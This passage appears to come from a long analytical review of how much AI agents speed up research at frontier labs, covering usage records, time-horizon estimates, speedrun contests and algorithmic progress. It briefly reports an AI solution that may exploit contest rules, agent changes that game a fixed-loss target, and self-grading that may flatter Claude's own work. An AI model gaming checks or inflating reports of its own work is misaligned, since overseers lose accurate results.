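Their study was not a randomised trial, so developers may have adopted agents just as they were starting ambitious projects. The comparison group only partly corrects for this. Releases are also an imperfect measure, because one release can contain ten improvements or a single fix. And the study leaves out software that companies use only internally. That includes most of a lab's research code, such as scripts that test a training method, which are useful without being released.

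Faulty code does not seem to explain the gap. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and AI came to write about 90% of them. The share that developers later reverted (undid) fell slightly, even though people reviewed a smaller share of the changes. This is fairly good evidence that the code worked, but it doesn't show that the code was useful, because developers have no reason to revert a working feature that nobody uses.

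METR, by contrast, looked at code that had not yet been merged. It found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests. This is a reason to distrust benchmark scores as a guide to usefulness, but we can't halve Anthropic's eightfold figure because of it, since that figure covers only code the company had already accepted.

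## Usage records from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Besides merging code, agents in a lab run experiments, watch training runs and answer technical questions. Labs can follow this work through usage records, which show what staff ask agents to do, how long the agents run and whether they succeed. OpenAI has published the most detailed records.

### OpenAI's figures for August 2026

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day through coding agents, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September 6, counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. It values usage at API prices, the prices outside customers would pay. Fortune (2026) called these sums "computing costs", but running its own models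 probably costs OpenAI less.

Until June, agents across the research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This ratio measures running time, not results, so a researcher who leaves eight agents running for an hour adds one agent-workday whether the agents fix eight bugs or repeat the same mistake. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

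The number of experiments is a more relevant measure. In August, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025. They rose along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its compute also grew significantly. More compute lets researchers run more experiments even without an agent's help, and OpenAI does not separate the effect of compute from that of Codex.

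One episode that month suggests that chips were scarce. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI tracked the chips it used for reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward, and found that Astra's allocation fell by 59% in the following week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. Since researchers could use them within days, they probably had many experiments waiting, and making researchers faster helps less when experiments are already waiting for chips. However, they may have otherwise skipped some of those experiments.

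Researchers also asked their colleagues for help less often. Several teams held office hours for people whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts declined in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. More reliable infrastructure could produce the same decline, but staff report that agents are very good at troubleshooting it. An agent that answers such a question saves time for both the researcher who was stuck and the colleague who would have helped, though OpenAI gives no estimate of the hours saved.

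OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's six research phases. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces, which understates the importance of planning. A decision to cancel an experiment takes one sentence, while the experiment's code may take thousands of lines. However, OpenAI says that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

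Agents also needed a lot of help with longer tasks. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". It said the system can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is consistent with the intervention figures only if it means that the system can do such tasks some of the time, with help.

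OpenAI says these findings fit a widespread impression among its staff that agents are meaningfully speeding up research. But it expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than these measures do, because researchers will spend more of their time on the work that is hardest to automate.

### The November update

OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* post, *The jagged frontier*, on November 18, 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that by October, the median researcher's daily usage was worth $2,400 and the 90th percentile's was worth $23,000. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher each day.

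The value of the median researcher's usage roughly quadrupled in two months, while average running time less than doubled. OpenAI attributed the rise in value partly to a shift to more expensive models, so dollar figures are a poor guide to how much more work agents are doing.

OpenAI also estimated how often agents succeeded with no human intervention. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegated. The success rate would rise even with the same model if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, while the figures would understate how much the models improved if they delegated harder tasks.

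Success also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. Some of the other 75% may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in, which can still save time, but *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes them all as failures.

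OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6).

The two answers also imply how much compute matters. If the elasticity is 1, losing 40% of labour does as much damage as losing 30% of compute only if compute has a weight of about 0.59 and labour 0.41. The agents would then raise the team's research output by only about 23% (1.67^0.41 ≈ 1.23). This is a rough calculation from hypothetical trades, and someone might accept a smaller team for three months but not for longer. But it shows how researchers can value agents very highly while their team's output rises modestly.

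In interviews, researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgement. They said people had come up with the ideas OpenAI sampled from the development of GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better than AI at coming up with ideas.

Some of the extra effort also goes into work that does not make models more capable. OpenAI's measure of contributions to safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. New staff and transfers from other teams explain part of the increase.

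### Google's assessment

Google interprets its own records more cautiously. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some parts of the work are becoming automated, with people still involved.

Both findings fit the DeepMind figures Huxiu reported, in which AI completed most code changes but usually needed repeated human instruction. Naam's estimate, discussed below, implies that agents at Google reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. A researcher who has to return to an agent every few minutes may still save time, but she can't leave it to run a study on its own.

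### How to estimate a time horizon from real work

Success rates by task length make it possible to estimate a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this works on a benchmark. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, has an agent attempt the tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

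P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The 50% horizon is h, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × 0.25^(1/k), which can be far shorter than h when k is small.

With real work, a company has to estimate both axes of the graph. The human time is a guess because nobody repeats the task without AI. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* uses such estimates to describe demand as well, and reports that by May 2026, 70.2% of users had made a request estimated to need more than an hour of human work. A request shows only what someone hoped an agent could do, so the company must also judge the outcome. OpenAI used an AI classifier for this in September and left out sessions whose outcome was unclear.

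The success rates from November are enough for a rough fit, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two bands on a logarithmic scale:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Slope of the curve (k) | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

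Two points determine this curve exactly, so no data remain to check the fit, and the 80% horizon is far outside the range of the data. But the table shows how much the horizon depends on the chosen success rate. Agents became much better at long tasks but remained unreliable.

The two kinds of horizon also measure different things. A benchmark task comes with all the information the agent needs and a way to grade the answer. At work, a researcher may forget to mention a constraint or change her mind halfway through, and if she then corrects the agent, OpenAI no longer counts the task as a success without intervention. A shorter horizon at work therefore partly reflects how people give instructions.

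### Naam's case against the benchmark projections

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters have badly overestimated what agents can do in real research. He finds that benchmark-based estimates of the 80%-success horizon are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

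A second comparison uses the strongest models available on September 1. Naam estimates their benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the real-work horizon he finds for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google. Those ratios imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI, close to the 16 minutes in the rough fit above, and 9 minutes for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections imply, so the gap is widening.

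His explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks a computer can grade, so they tend to choose clear-cut problems over messy ones. METR found that maintainers would reject many changes that pass a benchmark's tests, which supports this explanation.

Naam's choice of 80% makes his case look stronger than it would at 50%. In the rough fit, the 50% horizon at work grew 2.6 times in seven months, doubling about every five months. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time on METR's benchmark at roughly four months, which would give growth of about 3.4 times over the same period, so growth at work was only somewhat slower. The gap between the benchmark and work horizons is also smaller at 50% than at 80%. METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, about seven times OpenAI's 2.2 hours in October. The true ratio is probably larger, because models improved after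 Mythos Preview.

Which success rate to use depends on the consequences of failure. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task that it has a 46% chance of completing, and she needs half an hour to write the request and check the result. She saves about 53 minutes on average, even if a failed attempt produces nothing useful. But if she might miss an error that ruins a month-long training run, an 80% success rate is far too low. Agents can therefore speed up research well before anyone can trust them to do it alone, though Naam is right that forecasts of full automation require agents that can be trusted to work alone.

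Naam has added responses to three criticisms of his post, one of which concerns his choice of index. He converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons. Horizons have tended to grow exponentially with scores, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in the horizon. METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the 26.7-hour estimate is well above that. The ratio of 133 is therefore weak evidence. The ratio of 33 for the same models is more reliable, because it would still be 11 if the conversion had overstated horizons threefold.

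Another criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare the companies' records with estimates for the models they used. It might explain why the ratios rise so much when Naam uses estimates for the strongest models instead. It also matters for the forecasts, because one lab would be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

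Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because, he says, the company has not released any with comparable detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) doesn't provide that detail either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can neither confirm nor rule out a large lead.

The remaining criticism is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug in a system it can't access, or to find a speedup that doesn't exist. A human expert would fail too, but the result is still recorded as the agent's failure. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the fit above would give an 80% horizon of about 34 minutes instead of 16. If 30% were impossible, it would be about 77 minutes. Impossible tasks could explain a factor of 2 to 5, which is substantial but leaves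 most of the 33-fold gap unexplained. They affect the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon, because if one task in five is impossible, no agent can succeed on more than 80% of tasks.

### Anthropic's session records

The available Anthropic figures look much better than OpenAI's. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks staff gave it in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. In one such task, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested settings one at a time, found the debugging flag that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

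Anthropic sorts tasks by difficulty, from trivial to open-ended, not by how long they would take a person, so its 76% can't be compared with OpenAI's 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Claude judges the sessions and counts one as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. A researcher who fails to notice a subtle mistake won't correct it, so some failures may count as successes. Claude could also be too generous to work like its own. A constant bias would not produce a rise of 50 points, but a change in what staff think is worth asking for might produce part of it.

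Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds a measure of how much research AI performs itself. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision, whether or not it chose the task. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

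Anthropic tested that kind of judgement on a small scale. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a model scored badly on a benchmark. In each session, it found a point where the researcher took a detour that later proved unhelpful. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the first copy or the researcher had made the better choice.

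| Moments | Number | Model's suggestion judged better |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher took a detour | 129 | 64% (Mythos Preview) |
| Researcher chose well | 127 | About 20% |

The 64% does not show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so a model could win just by suggesting something different and sensible. Anthropic says that the comparison is not like for like.

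The second set is unfair in the other direction, because a model can at best tie with a researcher who has already found the best step. Anthropic added it to check whether the judge was biased. If the judge had favored Claude's suggestions regardless of quality, they would have won often in both sets, and they didn't. But hindsight may still affect the result. The judge has evidence that the detour failed and may have evidence that the good choice worked, whereas nobody tried the model's alternative.

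Ordinary research mixes good and bad decisions, so neither percentage describes it. If the two sets were typical, and researchers went wrong at one decision in ten, Claude's suggestion would be better about 24% of the time (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). It would be better more than half the time only if researchers went wrong at more than two thirds of their decisions. A lab that handed every decision to Claude would therefore probably do worse.

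Claude could still be useful as a second opinion when an investigation has stalled, since the researcher is more likely to have made a mistake then, but such moments are hard to recognise without hindsight. The test also helps measure change over time, because it used the same 129 moments for every model. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of them, compared with 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so Claude probably improved, but by an uncertain amount.

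### Estimating time savings from transcripts

Usage records can also provide an estimate of uplift. METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its own technical staff to see whether they could replace experiments in which some people work without AI. The basic calculation divides the time a person would have needed without the agent by the time they spent working with it. METR treats the resulting time savings of 1.5 to 13 times as an upper bound on productivity gains because the calculation omits several factors that reduce the true gain.

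Suppose someone works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them with an agent, on work that would take her 50 hours alone. The transcripts would show a fivefold time saving. But she works at her usual speed for the other 30 hours, so over the whole week she does 80 hours' worth of work in 40, an uplift of 2. Staff also tend to give agents the tasks where agents help most, so she couldn't expect the same fivefold saving on the remaining 30 hours.

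Some of the 50 hours may also be work she would never have done by hand. If half of those hours have little value, her uplift is closer to 1.4 (55/40).

The calculation is an upper bound only if the estimates of unaided time are not too low. It would also miss benefits that don't appear in a transcript, such as faster later work because of a tool an agent built. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic could apply the method to all of their research staff without asking anyone to stop using AI. A low upper bound would be good evidence against a large speedup, but a high one wouldn't show whether the speedup is large.

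## AI systems tested on research tasks, and improvements credited to them

It is easier to measure how much agents have improved with a fixed test than from usage records, because researchers keep changing what they ask agents to do. With every release, Anthropic gives the new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, much as a research engineer would. The rewritten code has to pass the same correctness checks as the original.

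In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real-world training speedups, because they depend heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. If a chip is idle 90% of the time waiting for data, fixing that fault makes training ten times faster. A frontier lab's own training code probably has few faults that large, because its specialists have been looking for them for years.

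The multiples also make the gap between Claude and a person look larger than it is. Each improvement multiplies the speed that earlier ones achieved, so counting doublings is fairer. The person achieves 2 doublings, Opus 4 about 1.6 and Mythos Preview about 5.7. The person would presumably also find more improvements in a week than in a day. Still, the comparison is sound because the code and the checks were the same throughout. In under a year, Claude went from slightly behind to far ahead of a person working for a few hours.

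Some other research benchmarks can no longer show such gains or separate good models from one another, because those models all score near the maximum. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later.

### METR's November 2026 update

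METR had a similar problem measuring time horizons, because it had too few long tasks for the best models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on harder tasks with checkable answers and found 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

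A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR has mostly based the human times on experienced contractors who are new to the task. A lab's own staff would already know the project and need less time, so an agent's horizon would be shorter if METR measured it against them.

An agent with a 50% success rate may solve some tasks every time and others never. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest only some of the time. A researcher who learns which tasks an agent solves reliably can get much more out of it than its average success rate suggests.

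The trend in METR's results seems more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including tasks that no person finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time might also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

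The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found from the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of length. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is a reason to discount some of the growth up to early 2025, when horizons passed through the easy range, but not the growth since.

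Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. In one, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

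Although no design was useful, METR rated the work of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America doesn't explain where the bar is. Presumably it marks a competent attempt, which can still fall short of something METR would want to use. If so, the number of useful designs would have stayed at zero all year even as the models improved.

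Designing an evaluation is much closer to what research scientists do than speeding up a given piece of code is. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for such higher-level work, so METR's attempt fills part of a gap. But someone has to read and grade every answer, and a few coarse grades aren't enough to estimate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

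### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun largely avoids the problem of unoptimised starting code, because people have already spent two years improving the code. Contestants race to train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, falls to 3.28. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

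Contestants invented Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training that developers outside the contest have since widely adopted. But the NanoGPT model is far smaller than frontier models, and many improvements to it may not work at a larger scale.

To put a value on agents' progress, METR first estimated what it costs for people to make the same progress. Two of the most prolific contestants recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion. These estimates were too low, and after correcting them METR arrived at about 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

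The records probably took more work than METR estimates, because both contestants said most of their time went into ideas that failed, and the estimate leaves out much of the background thinking. One contestant spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, while METR's total for everyone's work on all 82 records is about 1,650 hours. Neither contestant spent more than about $4,000 on computing, and one said "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." That may be true of a contest with two-minute training runs, but it is weak evidence about a lab whose experiments compete for thousands of chips.

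By August 2026, METR counted five NanoGPT records credited to AI, which together accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. In a similar contest to train an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, a substantial gain but not an unusually large one for the contest. METR also found no clear acceleration in seven public series of algorithmic improvements, including these two contests.

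Counts like these depend on contestants saying when they used AI. NanoGPT records came more regularly from September 2025, after eight slow months, and METR thinks uncredited AI help might explain some of the change.

### When people become the better buy

An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than a person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Suppose an agent finds a 1% speedup for $500 and then finds nothing more, while people would need $2,500 to match it. The agent's expenditure horizon is then $2,500, because people would achieve less with any smaller budget. The lab saves the most by stopping the agent at $500, which is $2,000 less than people would cost, and saves nothing if it runs the agent to the horizon.

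METR proposed this measure because agents have tended to beat people at small budgets and lose to them at large ones. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, this happens because running an agent again mostly finds improvements it has already found. If agents ever keep up with people at every budget, the curves will no longer cross and the measure will stop working.

METR's July 2026 results cover six models run on the speedrun. Each agent started from a March record of 85.56 seconds, had 32 chips for its experiments, and could spend up to $10,000 over five days.

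GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains were measurement noise. The same code takes a slightly different time on each run, so an agent that tries hundreds of changes and keeps the best score will seem to improve even if none of them works. When METR reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times, these two models' gains disappeared, so their expenditure horizon was about $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

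| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup after reruns | About 1.5% | About 1% |
| Share of the speedup that the contest's maintainer would accept | About 60% | About 50% |
| Expenditure horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
| Expenditure horizon if people need $2,500 per 1% | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Expenditure horizon if people need $10,000 per 1% | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's central estimate is that people would have needed about $3,750 to match Opus 4.8's 1.5%, much less than the $10,000 available for a run. If people needed $10,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8 would have been better value than people for the whole run. METR probably underestimates human effort, so the true horizons may be longer than its main figures. The estimate of human effort has much less effect on which models did best.

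The runs were also wasteful. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents always had chips available. METR expects that a better setup would produce the same improvements at lower cost but doubts that it would produce many more.

The agents' best ideas were real engineering, such as when GPT-5.5 noticed from its logs that loading data was slowing each step and rewrote that code. The maintainer called this the "coolest one" of the batch. But the agents spent much of their effort adjusting settings. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, and the maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", useful for the contest but less so for other models. The maintainer would have rejected some changes, such as one that stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. This saves time in a contest to reach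 a fixed loss, but a lab wants the lowest loss it can get.

The starting record already included improvements by AI, so the agents may have had fewer easy ones left to find, which could make the results understate their ability. But OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained their models on the contest, which would make the models look better here than on a lab's unpublished problems. METR found such contamination when it started agents from a much older record.

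A gain of 1% to 1.5% matches only one or two typical human contributions. METR concludes that agents working alone have so far had a minimal effect on progress in NanoGPT. The result doesn't cover people working with agents, which is how the labs do most of their research.

### People and agents on the same task

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people worked with AI agents. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and asked them all to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further). Each participant had eight hours of active working time. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

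Everyone in the pilot had AI and was given the same task, so METR avoided the problems that had undermined its earlier trial, where people refused to take part or withheld tasks. The pilot also shows directly that a better model made people faster.

However, 1.8 is the gain over an older model, so it can't be compared with the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff estimated relative to having no AI. Like Anthropic's own test, the task also has a single number to improve and quick feedback on every attempt. A researcher who used Fable 5 to choose among research directions might gain much less.

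### Improvements in the labs' own systems

Labs have also announced improvements that AI made to the systems they use every day. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to code and an automatic test to decide which to keep. It found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. This made an important kernel (a routine that runs on the chip) 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

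The gap between 23% and 1% follows from Amdahl's law. A routine that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time. If that shortens total training time by 1%, the routine must have taken up about 5% of the total. Even an infinitely fast version would have shortened training by only about 5%. To speed up training substantially, AI has to improve many parts of the system or find an idea that affects all of them.

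Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a 1% gain is worth about three days of progress, and a lab would need about 110 independent gains of that size to supply a full year's progress. One percent of a frontier training run is still a lot of money, so AlphaEvolve could easily be worthwhile for Google without noticeably changing the pace of AI research. The effect on that pace depends on how many such gains the labs' agents find, and how many of them people would have found anyway.

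OpenAI reported a larger gain for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. The model launched and monitored the training of a speculator, which is usually a small model that guesses the next few words so that the large model only has to check them. The resulting improvements made token generation over 15% more efficient, according to the OpenAI announcement that METR quotes. Launching and monitoring the training doesn't show that Sol had the idea.

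With a 15% gain, the same output needs about 13% fewer chips. If a lab used a third of its compute to generate text, this would free about 4% of its total compute for other work, including experiments. That would help research indirectly, much as buying more chips would, but it would not make the model more capable.

OpenAI said more recently that Codex helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. This could be more important, because a better idea for the first stage of training can improve the whole run. But we can't estimate a speedup from such a general statement without knowing how large the gain was and how long people would have taken to find it.

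Some reported successes are also in doubt. In the CIFAR-10 contest, METR lists a later claim that a solution developed using a Claude Fable model took 1.828 seconds. The contest has not accepted it as a record, and METR cautions that the solution may exploit the rules instead of training the classifier better.

### Why announcements are hard to add up

Labs tend to publish what worked. Suppose one lab uses agents to try to improve three parts of its training system and succeeds with all three, while another tries a hundred parts and also improves three. Their announcements could be identical, even though the first lab's agents succeeded far more often. METR describes reporting on AI's contributions as biased towards successes, which makes it hard to generalise from the reported cases.

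Labs also rarely say in their announcements what they would have done without AI. If Google's engineers would have found the faster kernel a month later, AlphaEvolve saved Google a month. But if they would never have looked for it because they had more important work, Google would not have had any of the gain without AlphaEvolve. The size of the improvement is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to work out which is true.

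Secrecy could also hide progress. More efficient ways to train models give labs a commercial advantage, so they have good reason to keep them secret. METR thinks it quite plausible that labs are finding such improvements at an increasing rate without disclosing them. The public contests may therefore understate progress, while the labs' announcements show an unrepresentative selection of it.

Outsiders may also get less help from the same models than lab staff do. Anthropic has limited what Claude Fable 5 will do for the public on frontier model development, such as building systems for pretraining. At first it did not tell users when the limits applied, so someone who found the model unhelpful on such work could easily have mistaken the restriction for a lack of ability. Anthropic later made the limits visible.

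### A research project run by agents

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents did nearly all of the research. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel. They studied an AI safety question, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

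Anthropic measured the result on a scale between two reference points. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when researchers train it on correct answers. The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

Share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. If the floor were 60% correct answers and the ceiling 80%, the humans' result would be 64.6% correct and the agents' 79.4%.

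Two people working for a week put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' time, and might have got much further with 800 hours. The costs were closer, since 80 hours at the $150 an hour that METR uses would come to $12,000, before paying for any experiments. A lab can also start more agents the same day, but it can't easily hire ten times as many researchers for a week. On this problem, the agents reached a result that Anthropic's two researchers hadn't, for a similar amount of money.

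People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which helped the agents with the part that is hardest to automate. A clear score makes an open question more like the NanoGPT contest, where agents can try many ideas and keep whichever scores best.

The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents' method may have depended on details of the small models they used, as some of the rejected NanoGPT changes depended on the exact finishing line. Or it may work only at small scale, as many human researchers' ideas do. A lab can find out whether a method works on large models only by testing it on them, and those tests cost the same however little the agents' earlier work cost.

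## The rate of algorithmic progress

If AI is speeding up research at the frontier labs, the compute they need to reach a given level of performance should be falling faster than it used to. The speed of that fall, called the rate of algorithmic progress, reflects every improvement used in a finished model, including those a lab kept secret, unlike a list of AI's successes. But it doesn't show whether people or AI found the improvements, and outsiders can estimate it only roughly.

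### Effective compute

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the amount of extra compute that would have had the same effect. A model's effective compute is:

E = A × C

C is physical compute, counted in arithmetic operations. A is an efficiency factor that compares the model's training methods with those of an earlier year. Suppose a lab trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and last year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ to produce one as good. A is then about 3.3.

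To estimate A, researchers compare many models of different sizes and dates. In a simple version, they fit this equation:

L = k − b × log₂C − c × t

If doubling the compute lowers a model's loss by 0.04, and better methods lower it by 0.005 for each month later the model is published, with the same compute, then eight months of better methods lower the loss as much as doubling the compute (0.04/0.005 = 8). The compute needed to reach a given loss therefore halves every eight months.

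Eight months is also the main estimate of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and news articles. Their equation separates the size of a model from the amount of data:

L = P / (N × e^(gt))^α + Q / (D × e^(ht))^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and t is now in years. The rates g and h describe how quickly newer methods get more out of each parameter and each piece of text. P, Q, α and β are constants. Since training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, A grows at the rate g + h, and compute needs halve every ln 2/(g + h) years.

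A halving time of T months means a 2^(12/T)-fold gain each year, so eight months corresponds to about a 2.8-fold gain. But the published paper gives a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. An earlier version gave a narrower 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, which Epoch AI still uses in its summary.

The interval is wide partly because newer models also tended to be larger, which makes it hard to tell how much of the drop in loss came from size and how much from better methods. Ho and colleagues also can't tell whether progress came from better data or from better use of the same data.

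The paper checked whether progress had sped up after various dates between 2016 and 2020. Only 2017 showed a pronounced difference, and there was no strong evidence of a drastic speedup overall. But there was too little data to detect a modest one. For example, a progress multiplier of 1.8 would cut the halving time from 8 months to 4.4, which is still well inside the published interval.

### From 2.8 times a year to 6

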